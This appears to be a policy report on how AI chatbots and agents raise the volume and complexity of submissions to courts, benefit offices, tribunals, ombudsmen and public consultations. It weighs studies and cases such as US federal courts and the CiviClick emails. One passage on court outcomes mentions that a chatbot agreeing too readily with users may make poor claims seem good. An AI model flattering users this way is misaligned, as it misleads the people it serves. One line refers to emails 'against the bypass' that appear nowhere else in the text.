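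Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score 2.7 million applications, for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, on how closely each was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored gave a worker the same advantage as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $150. By the spring and summer of 2024, this had fallen to about $15. Tailoring had also stopped predicting whether the person hired would complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took workers less time scored higher.

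Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so they suggest where the market might be heading rather than measuring what has happened.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tests this more directly by studying the launch of the AI tool itself in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%, which may be bad for newcomers. However, Cui and colleagues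 found no change in total hiring over about five months after the launch.

How far this applies to government depends on what the official is trying to find out. The effort put into a benefit claim should not count, because a person either qualifies or does not, and an official who can no longer favour well-written forms may even become fairer. Effort does matter in a consultation meant to show how strongly people feel. An official who cannot judge that from the letters may do what the employers did and rely on reputation, which would favour the organisations she already knows.

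### Why nobody holds back

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the congestion game, an idea from game theory, to explain why people don't submit less when an agency is overloaded. In a congestion game, people share a resource, and how well it serves each of them depends on how many others use it. Here the resource is officials' attention. Each sender gains visibility by submitting more, but the added volume slows the service for everyone.

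Traffic is the standard example of what economists call an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook on traffic modelling, describes a driver who takes the freeway to save a minute or two and delays each of the other drivers by a few seconds. On a crowded road, those seconds add up to a substantial loss of time.

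In the one-official queue, when arrivals rise from 95 to 96 a week, the mean time to a decision rises from 0.2 weeks to 0.25. The extra case spends a quarter of a week in the office, and each of the other 95 spends an extra twentieth of a week there, which adds up to 4.75 weeks. So 95% of the added waiting falls on other people, and whoever sent the extra case has no reason to take it into account.

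Freelancer.com is an example of how this can affect senders. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled nearly the same share of jobs, so a worker who kept sending the same number of applications could expect less than half as much work. AI was probably not the only cause, because the later period also had many more workers competing for fewer jobs.

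Making messages more expensive can therefore help even the people who send them. Anderson and de Palma (2009), in *Information congestion*, modelled junk mail, spam and telemarketing, where people pay attention according to how useful the average message is. If sending costs more, the average message may improve, and people may examine more messages. In related work on advertisers who are "shouting to be heard", Anderson and de Palma found that all the senders would prefer less shouting and that a higher cost of sending can leave them all better off. But dropping out can do more harm to a tenant claiming benefits, who may lose the flat, than to an advertiser, who loses a possible sale.

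### The valid claims that friction kept out

Friction was a bad filter in one important respect, because it kept out many people with good claims. Moynihan and colleagues report that nearly everyone eligible for Social Security pensions in the United States receives them. Estimates from the 2000s and early 2010s were much lower for means-tested programmes, which therefore demand more proof: about two-thirds of eligible people received food stamps, 50% to 70% received Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), and 30% to 60% received unemployment insurance. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) likewise concludes that these frictions can substantially limit eligible people's access.

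Van Zandt's argument for a cost on sending works best if the cost deters people with little to say, but in public services it often deters those who cope worst with forms. For this reason, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) treat administrative burdens as a key source of inequality in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. In an American experiment on college applications, low-income students whose grades were already good enough for selective colleges received a packet about suitable colleges, their real cost and a voucher for free applications. They were 46% more likely than a control group to attend a selective college.

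Some of the friction was deliberate. Moynihan and colleagues followed Medicaid in Wisconsin under three governors and found that the paperwork grew or shrank with each governor's political philosophy. They also think many burdens serve a legitimate purpose, such as checking that applicants qualify, but Loosemore calls the reliance on frustrating services unfair and "politically convenient". Loosemore expects much of the new demand to be legitimate and some to be fraudulent.

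An agency could get some idea of how many additional claims reflect real need by comparing their success rate with that of earlier claims. If the rates are similar, the effort of filing was probably deterring people with real needs. If the additional claims succeed much less often, easier filing is bringing in weaker claims. The comparison would be rough, because a chatbot can make a weak claim look strong and tired officials make more mistakes.

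The queue would be just as long if every new claim were valid, but the case for hiring another official instead of charging a fee would be stronger. The money for benefits may also run out. TNO points out that governments plan for people not to claim, and according to Schmitz and colleagues, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. A department that has budgeted for two-thirds of the people it has promised to help will run short if the other third apply.

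## Evidence from courts, complaints bodies and records offices

Many people already use AI to deal with the state. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for this kind of help, and the legal charity JUSTICE published its main finding under the title *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*. It is harder to tell whether public bodies are busier as a result. People don't have to disclose that a chatbot wrote their letter, so researchers rely on officials' reports, changes in caseloads since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

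### Eighty-four suspected cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched for agentic flooding in 12 countries. A language model with web search listed 2,288 candidate services, from benefit claims to records requests. Further model calls researched and reviewed the candidates, and one of the researchers made the final decisions. A service had to meet three criteria:

- There was a plausible, specific way for AI to make submissions to it cheaper.
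- An official statement or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 services, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Most of the others failed because nobody had publicly blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%, with both changes in half. In 87%, the main cause was that chatbots could easily write text that sounded legally competent.

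Those percentages partly reflect how easily officials can detect AI use. A planning officer may recognise a chatbot's prose in a 20-page letter, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an AI agent filled it in. If agents submitted many short forms, officials would see only a higher total, which they have less reason to attribute to AI.

This design can't show that AI caused the surges, because a service entered the dataset only if somebody had already blamed AI for its surge. There is no comparison group of similar services that AI had not affected. Only 25 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. Such mistakes may not have been independent,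 however, since officials read the same news, and an office that wants a bigger budget has a reason to blame something outside its control. On the other hand, the third criterion probably excluded many real cases. The dataset is therefore useful for deciding where to look for flooding, but it is a poor guide to how common flooding is.

Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for funding and calls to relax legal duties to reply, but nothing as bad as some earlier mass-comment campaigns. Small countermeasures seemed to work, although nobody measured how well. The volume figures end in 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

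### How the risk matrix ranks services

In the more severe cases, each successful submission was worth money or obliged the agency to do a lot of work, and the service had coped until then mainly because applying was difficult. Schmitz and colleagues built a risk matrix around these observations, with 13 factors that may predict how likely a service is to be flooded with submissions and how bad the flood would be. Tax administration and courts rank near the top. Pothole reporting would rank low, because it was never very hard and the person reporting gains little.

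Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over matters such as pensions and benefits, are among the severe cases. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues do not score their cases on the matrix, but its main factors are easy to apply here.

| Factor | Effect on risk | In the social courts |
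|---|---|---|
| Access to AI that can do the task | Raises likelihood | Free chatbots can draft a claim |
| Open format | Raises likelihood | Few limits on the length or number of submissions |
| Effort required before AI | Raises likelihood | Claimants had to make a legal argument about complicated rules |
| Value of winning | Raises likelihood | A win can mean a pension or a benefit |
| Spare capacity | Lowers severity | Little, because people have to read free text |
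| Legal duty to respond | Raises severity | The court must deal with each claim |
| Cost of a submission that succeeds | Raises severity | Court proceedings, then often a payment |

According to Schmitz and colleagues, claimants are contesting refusals more often because it has become easy to do so. They found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning have improved. The simple filing rule predicts this pattern. A 55% increase in filings would take a court from 80% of its capacity to 124%, and its backlog would then grow every week.

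But Schmitz and colleagues took the figure from a legal news site, and it rests on the courts' own view of the cause. If benefit offices had refused more applications in 2025, the courts would have received more claims anyway. Comparing the number of refusals with the number of claims would help to separate the two explanations. The matrix also draws only on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet checked whether the services it ranks highest are the ones that get flooded with submissions.

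### People who sue without a lawyer

The evidence from US federal courts is much more detailed. Suing in one without a lawyer is difficult. A plaintiff must pay a $405 filing fee, explain why a federal court can hear the case, and set out facts that will survive an early motion to dismiss. For about two decades, people representing themselves accounted for roughly 11% of civil cases. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that this share reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,000 a year to 41,000.

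Nearly all the additional cases came from plaintiffs representing themselves, whose numbers almost doubled, while the number of defendants representing themselves fell. In all but six states, the number of cases exceeded the state's highest annual total from 2005 to 2022.

Self-represented cases in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Immigrants who had waited a long time for decisions on their applications were sharing instructions online for suing the immigration agency in Vermont, where the court was known to be fast. One guide advised readers to have Microsoft Copilot draft the papers and to pay a lawyer $150 to check them. This is unusually direct evidence of how AI can lead to new lawsuits, though Vermont is too small to affect the national figures much. The new cases need not be frivolous, since each of these immigrants had a real application pending.

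Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and other events on a case's official record. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. There were nearly twice as many of these cases, and entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

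The courts have kept up so far. About the same proportion of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working harder or giving each document less attention, but the records cannot show which.

To check for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The 18% is 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and underrepresents self-represented people, so it can't be used to estimate how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

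### Do the AI-written cases fail more often?

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a second study, reached a similar total using a different method. It analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Their share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year after it.

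Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 self-represented complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary) instead of using a commercial detector. Some people wrote like this before chatbots, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate, which left 13.9% of the recent complaints that did not use a standard court form.

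The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others, but they did worse in court. Of the finished cases, 61.1% of the flagged ones were dismissed, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the flagged cases tended to end earlier. Win rates did not differ significantly, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side, too few to tell whether the rates really differ.

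Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that the mix of outcomes for self-represented cases had hardly changed. The two results are compatible because flagged complaints made up about one in six of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only a little over one point.

The study does not establish that using a chatbot makes a case more likely to fail. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, and newcomers may make more procedural mistakes regardless of how their papers are written. AI may also lead people to file weaker cases that nobody would have filed before, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user could add to this by making a poor claim seem good. The study cannot separate these explanations, and many of the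 recent cases are still open.

### The Georgetown reply

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI for an increase that has other plausible causes. Shah and Levy say early on that they have not identified a causal effect, but they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, so the criticism is fair.

The growth that began in 2021, well before ChatGPT, was at first a recovery from the pandemic. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, which give somewhat higher shares than the series behind the 16.8% figure, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021 and returned to 14.1% in 2022. It then climbed to 19.9% by 2025, a break from the earlier pattern that the recovery does not explain. The break does not closely match ChatGPT's release, however, because the main series was flat in the 2023 fiscal year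 and rose steeply only in 2024. Slow adoption of AI would explain the delay, but so would any other cause that took hold in late 2023.

Georgetown Law favors an economic explanation. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and lenders sue people who fall behind on payments and can't afford a lawyer. But those people are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still lead more people to sue an employer or a lender without a lawyer. If it were the main cause, a larger share of plaintiffs should ask the court to waive the filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because the total grew so much, this still implies that the number of plaintiffs with waivers rose by roughly 30%, while the number without rose by about 70%. Hardship may well account for part of the increase, but probably not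 for most of it.

The self-represented share may have risen before, around the financial crisis. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but Shah and Levy describe their main series as steady at about 11% in those years. If Georgetown Law is right, a bad economy can, without AI, produce a rise two-thirds as large as the recent one.

The economic argument weakens another of Shah and Levy's findings even more. They report that self-representation grew mostly in "simple" cases, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in complex ones, such as patents. They take this as a sign that AI is helping with the paperwork. But they define simple cases as those in which people often represented themselves before AI. Anything that made lawyers harder to afford would probably also increase self-representation mostly in those cases,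 especially since patent holders, as Georgetown Law points out, tend to be rich.

Political changes may also have contributed to the rise in self-represented cases. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. With fewer officials to bring cases for them, people may have brought their own. These changes cannot explain the growth up to the end of the fiscal year in September 2024, when the share had already reached 14.5%. But more than half of the increase in the number of self-represented cases came in the following year. Docket entries also began to grow only in 2025, so the 158% figure is the most open to this objection.

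Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors. They can wrongly flag people writing in a second language, they miss text that someone has paraphrased, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal documents. Shah and Levy's own test largely answers the last point, because it produced only one false alarm in 800 older complaints. It is less reassuring about second-language writers, since the sample includes so few self-represented people. If AI text was missed, the true share would be higher than 18%. The finding that AI use in complaints is growing fast still holds, and Cohen-Sasson's different method supports it. Neither detector can show whether a person who used AI would have sued without it.

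Finally, the reply objects that Shah and Levy treat people without lawyers as a burden. It notes that these litigants now lose outright less often and settle slightly more often, that filings by people with lawyers grew by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, and that some companies use AI to sue debtors in bulk. These are good reasons not to blame self-represented people for the courts' problems, but they do not show that the courts have less work, because strong cases also take up judges' time.

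### British tribunals, ombudsmen and records offices

British evidence consists mostly of official totals and the impressions of people who read the post, many of which were gathered in a Guardian report in November 2026. According to Media Drum World's account of that report, a caseworker for a Labour MP said that half of the office's emails involved AI, and a union representative said that casework had at least doubled in MPs' offices that keep their own figures. Council staff recognise AI by a letter's length, its bullet points and certain stock phrases, so they will sometimes miss AI-written letters and mistake human-written ones for AI.

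The most striking figures come from employment tribunals, where individuals brought 14,000 new claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and 70,000 were open at the end of June. The quotation about everyone having "a free lawyer" comes from an employer facing one of these claims. But the backlog has grown both because claims have risen and because tribunals have disposed of fewer. Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026) reports that the tribunals received 50,000 individual claims over the year to March and disposed of only 26,000. In the last quarter of 2025, according to the official *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025*, individual claims rose by 54% on a year earlier while disposals fell by 34%. Longer AI-written claims might slow a tribunal down, but a shortage of judges would also reduce disposals.

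Figures from the stage before a tribunal claim suggest that chatbots' help with drafting does not fully explain the rise in claims. Workers usually have to notify the conciliation service Acas before they can claim. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* shows that individual cases rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025. A notification is a short form, so a chatbot saves little writing at this stage. Chatbots could still have increased notifications by telling people that they had a claim, but redundancies would also increase them.

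Appeals over social security and child support have also increased. The *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* puts them at their highest level since 2019/20, so tribunals received at least as many that year, before AI chatbots were widely used.

Freedom of information (FOI) requests, which public bodies have a legal deadline to answer, have risen less than the complaints about them suggest. Transport for London received a record 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak two years earlier. Its audit committee was more concerned about appeals that looked AI-generated and made technical, often inaccurate arguments. In Scotland, the information commissioner told an event run by the civic technology charity mySociety that requests were at unprecedented levels for several reasons, including AI, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026).

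The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees FOI law, published *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* in May 2026. The guidance deals with requests that misquote the law and with larger numbers of requests that need clarification before staff can start work. Some are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. The ICO wrote the guidance in response to reports from public authorities, so it is good evidence that many of them have the same problem, but it does not measure the problem. For British records offices, the evidence that AI makes requests more complex looks stronger than the evidence that it makes them more numerous.

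Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints that an organisation has failed to resolve, report both. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* uses three years of monthly figures obtained from a dozen British complaints bodies, including the Housing Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about social housing in England. The numbers fluctuated but generally rose. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's part in the rise, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial. Some of the changes certainly have other causes. The Pensions Ombudsman, for example, had a rush of complaints in 2023 because its online form had been out of action.

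The ombudsman for public services in Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, an increase of 10%. *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* (Haines) reports that the office's casework director told a committee of the Welsh parliament that AI tools were contributing to the increase, partly by sending people to the ombudsman before they had complained to the public body itself. The same committee was considering the office's request for a larger budget, so the office had an interest in stressing its workload. Her claim may still be right, and her staff can count the complaints that arrive too early.

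The Financial Ombudsman Service examined a recent sample of complaints and found that up to a third appeared to be largely AI-written, according to a blog post by its chief operating officer quoted in Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Some of these took caseworkers a long time to verify. Some claims firms and solicitors were also charging clients for long AI-generated submissions full of mistakes.

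### The fivefold rise in American consumer complaints

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies, have risen about fivefold in a few years. Rosenbaum mentions an American study that found signs of AI text in 18% of them. These figures suggest that AI writing can explain only part of the rise. If 100 complaints became 500, 90 of them (18%) would show signs of AI text. Even if nobody would have sent those 90 without AI, they would make up less than a quarter of the 400 additional complaints.

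The limit is not strict, because more people have probably started to use AI since the study, and a chatbot that merely suggests complaining leaves no trace in the complaint's text. Even so, other causes must matter a great deal. Complaints had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Most complaints concern credit reports, and credit-repair companies have long submitted template complaints about these for paying customers. The bureau's retreat from enforcement in 2025 may also have given people more to complain about.

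## AI-written comments in public consultations

Officials hold public consultations to learn what they have overlooked and how a planned rule would affect people, whereas people file complaints and lawsuits to have their own cases settled. Chatbots can help more people respond to consultations, but they can also produce so many comments that officials miss the useful ones. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies must consult the public on most new regulations and usually post the comments online.

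### How notice and comment works

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which fills them in by regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Tax Regulations* (2026). The agency publishes a proposal, lets interested people comment, and then issues a final rule with its response to the comments. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. The median comment period was about two months for ten tax proposals that GAO picked at random.

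The agency must consider and respond to every significant comment. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if true, could require a change in the rule. One engineer's letter showing that a required safety valve fails in cold weather would qualify, but "I hate this rule" would not, however many people send it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to a significant comment about what would happen if some states dropped out.

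Comments do not count as votes. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, explains that the law generally neither requires nor allows agencies to take public opinion into account. The number of comments would be a poor guide to public opinion anyway, since commenters are not a representative sample.

A large volume of comments can still do harm. Staff have to read all of them to find the substantive ones, such as a letter from an engineer, and if they miss one, opponents of the rule have grounds to sue. Tax officials told GAO that some taxpayers already challenge regulations by arguing that the agency did not deal properly with the comments. More comments also delay new rules, which benefits anyone who prefers the existing ones. A comment may also contain an invented fact, such as a false injury statistic. Brookings notes that staff work hard to check such claims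 and that courts can also catch errors. However, staff with too much to read will check less. Where politicians make the decision, they may count the letters regardless of the official procedure.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing down or favouring particular websites. Almost 22 million comments, a record, arrived before the deadline, and another three million came afterwards. Only about 6% were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a study for the federal government. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the proposal's public file within the same second.

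The article, citing the New York Attorney General, reports that 9.3 million comments were submitted under false identities, more than seven million of them by a single submitter. The submitter was a college student who used software to make up names and addresses. The 9.3 million figure covers only fake comments in favour of net neutrality. The Attorney General's 2021 investigation also found 8.5 million fake comments against it, from a campaign that broadband companies had paid for, bringing the total to almost 18 million. Contractors in that campaign had mostly used real people's details without their consent.

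The five commissioners voted along party lines to repeal the rules that December, so the comment count probably did not affect the outcome. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded that such comments took up agencies' time but were not a crisis, and found no evidence of widespread harm to the rules. However, its interviews with agency staff date from 2020, when nearly all mass comments were still copies of one another.

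### What language models change

Agencies handle duplicate comments with software that groups those with similar wording. Richard Revesz, who headed the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in 2024 that one agency had used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. If a staff member needs two minutes to review each distinct comment, 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work. If a campaign had used a language model to word all 300,000 differently, reviewing them would take the same person about five years.

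Campaigns had tried to disguise copied comments before. In the net neutrality docket, the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that software had apparently assembled by swapping synonyms in a template. He could find them because the sentences all had the same structure. A language model can also change the structure, add a personal story and reorder the arguments.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that AI-generated comments make it harder for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, to identify duplicates. GAO also found that the IRS has no policy on mass comments or comments written with AI, and recommended that it develop one. IRS officials are considering using an AI tool to analyse comments, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*. A tool that groups comments by meaning could recover much of the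 lost time, provided that it does not bury detailed technical comments in a broad category such as "safety concerns".

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether officials would notice machine-written comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid. He generated the comments with GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models, and submitted 1,001 of them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments on the plan. He then told the agency and withdrew them. In a separate survey, people who tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance.

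In a 2020 field experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on six issues to over 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3. The response rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower overall, with no clear difference on three of the issues. A reply doesn't show that the email changed anybody's mind, and an assistant may well have sent the reply. But if legislators' offices could not recognise text from a 2020 model, they are unlikely to recognise text from a current one.

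### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known recent case is weaker evidence about AI than most accounts suggest. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

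The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) used public records to establish that the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company and took credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

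The district's staff had doubts about the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, separately reached four more people, who all denied sending anything.

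Three of the five people who replied denied sending an email. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to establish how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, since people who learn that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply than people who sent an email themselves. The district said that it had too few answers for a definitive conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three people might have forgotten sending the emails, and said that the company had approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 emails would require a response from only about one in 25 of them.

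Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the emails. After the story appeared, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, though it was doing so in others. He would not explain how the letters were produced, citing confidentiality. A version of the article from before this denial was reprinted under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but it too says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Despite its headline, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and still could not establish that AI was involved.

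The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and Klink had an obvious interest in agreeing. But the board also faced other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court, according to Government Technology. Members who voted no talked about cost. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, members who had opposed the rules put the cost at $7 billion and said the vote was the first in over 25 years in which the board had rejected a regulation against its staff's advice. They credited "an effort to educate the public". To change the result, the emails would have had to sway at least two of the seven members who voted no, because a tie would normally have defeated the rules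 too.

### A hundred thousand names against a tax

In February 2026 Washington State's legislature was considering an income tax on people who earn more than $1 million a year. Anyone can register support or opposition on its website before a hearing, without giving a reason. By the day before a House hearing, more than 100,000 names were registered against the tax and fewer than 10,000 were in favour or undecided, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). The names registered against the tax included those of leaders of unions campaigning for it and of Victoria Hunt, a state senator and one of its sponsors. Hunt said that somebody had signed in on her behalf without permission. The House clerk opened an investigation.

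A headline in March described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The freely available opening of that article, *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026), describes false names but gives no evidence of AI. The claim is also doubtful because registering takes a name and a few clicks, so there was nothing for a language model to write. A short program of the kind people used in 2017 could have filled in the form thousands of times.

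Opponents of the tax rejected the accusation. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager who led the campaign against it, said that even if the wildest claims were true, the bill would still be the most unpopular in history. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* recounts that Republicans in the state senate pointed to the website's safeguards and that their supporters posted "I'm not a bot" on social media. Their objection had some merit, because a few dozen known forgeries leave room for tens of thousands of real opponents. Washington's voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in a century, although polls suggested that this one could be popular. KUOW observes that sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups organise their members. The legislature passed the tax despite the opposition.

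### False names, campaign letters and honest help

Reports about "AI comments" often run together practices that call for different responses:

- False identity: the person whose name is on the comment did not send it or agree to it, as with the lobbying firm's emails against the bypass.
- Organised drafting: a campaign writes the comment, and a real person agrees to send it. Campaigns did this with printed postcards long before AI, and it is normally legal. With a language model, the campaign can make 20,000 letters look as if 20,000 people had each sat down to write.
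- Honest AI help: someone with a view of her own asks a chatbot to put it into words.

People can submit comments under someone else's name without using AI. In New Mexico, residents found their names on letters supporting a data centre after canvassers for the project had approached them. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that the state's environment department has learned of about 42 possibly fraudulent comments among more than 17,500. Nobody has alleged that AI wrote them. There may be more, since the department knows only about those that somebody noticed and reported. It now emails each commenter to ask whether the comment is theirs.

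A new Californian law draws similar distinctions. Senate Bill 1159, which its sponsor introduced after the South Coast story, forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency. People may still use a chatbot to improve their letters, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sheppard, *California Government Access Law Amendments*, 2026). If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the emails that prompted it, even if every name on them was false. Older laws against fraud and impersonation might have covered them.

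Organised drafting is the hardest of these cases to judge. A member of a tenants' union may agree with every word of a letter that the union's software wrote, and she is entitled to send it. But an official who reads 500 such letters may think that 500 tenants independently noticed the same fault in a rule, when one employee noticed it and a model wrote 500 versions of the complaint. Requiring campaigns to disclose which letters they drafted would help more than asking the tenants whether they sent the letters, because the tenants did send them.

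### How much AI text agencies get

Few people have systematically looked for AI text in public comments, and the one small count available found little of it. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and on satellites, through Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on court complaints. Pangram classed 131 as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as containing some AI text. In one of those 11, from the satellite company Embratel, the parts about the company's own situation looked human and the more routine arguments about technical rules looked AI-assisted. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the post that announced these results.

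The two FCC proceedings drew mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, many of which would have hired lawyers to comment even without AI. The Technology Policy Institute accepts that a flood of comments is more likely where the number of comments can pass for public support. Such proceedings are rare but large. Of the ten tax proposals GAO sampled, one drew 11,050 comments and four drew five or fewer. CFO Brew reports that a 2023 proposal on digital assets drew more than 44,000. Checking a sample of comments from a docket that size would provide much better evidence about flooding than either FCC proceeding can.

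### The bill in Congress

H.R. 9643, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, would require federal agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish one example with a count instead of every copy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, 2026). Each agency would need a policy on computer-generated comments, which the bill defines as those whose substance comes primarily from software. Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the bill in July 2026. On 22 July the House oversight committee voted 24–19 to send an amended version to the full House (LegiScan, *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, 2026). The vote followed party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, according to Legis1.

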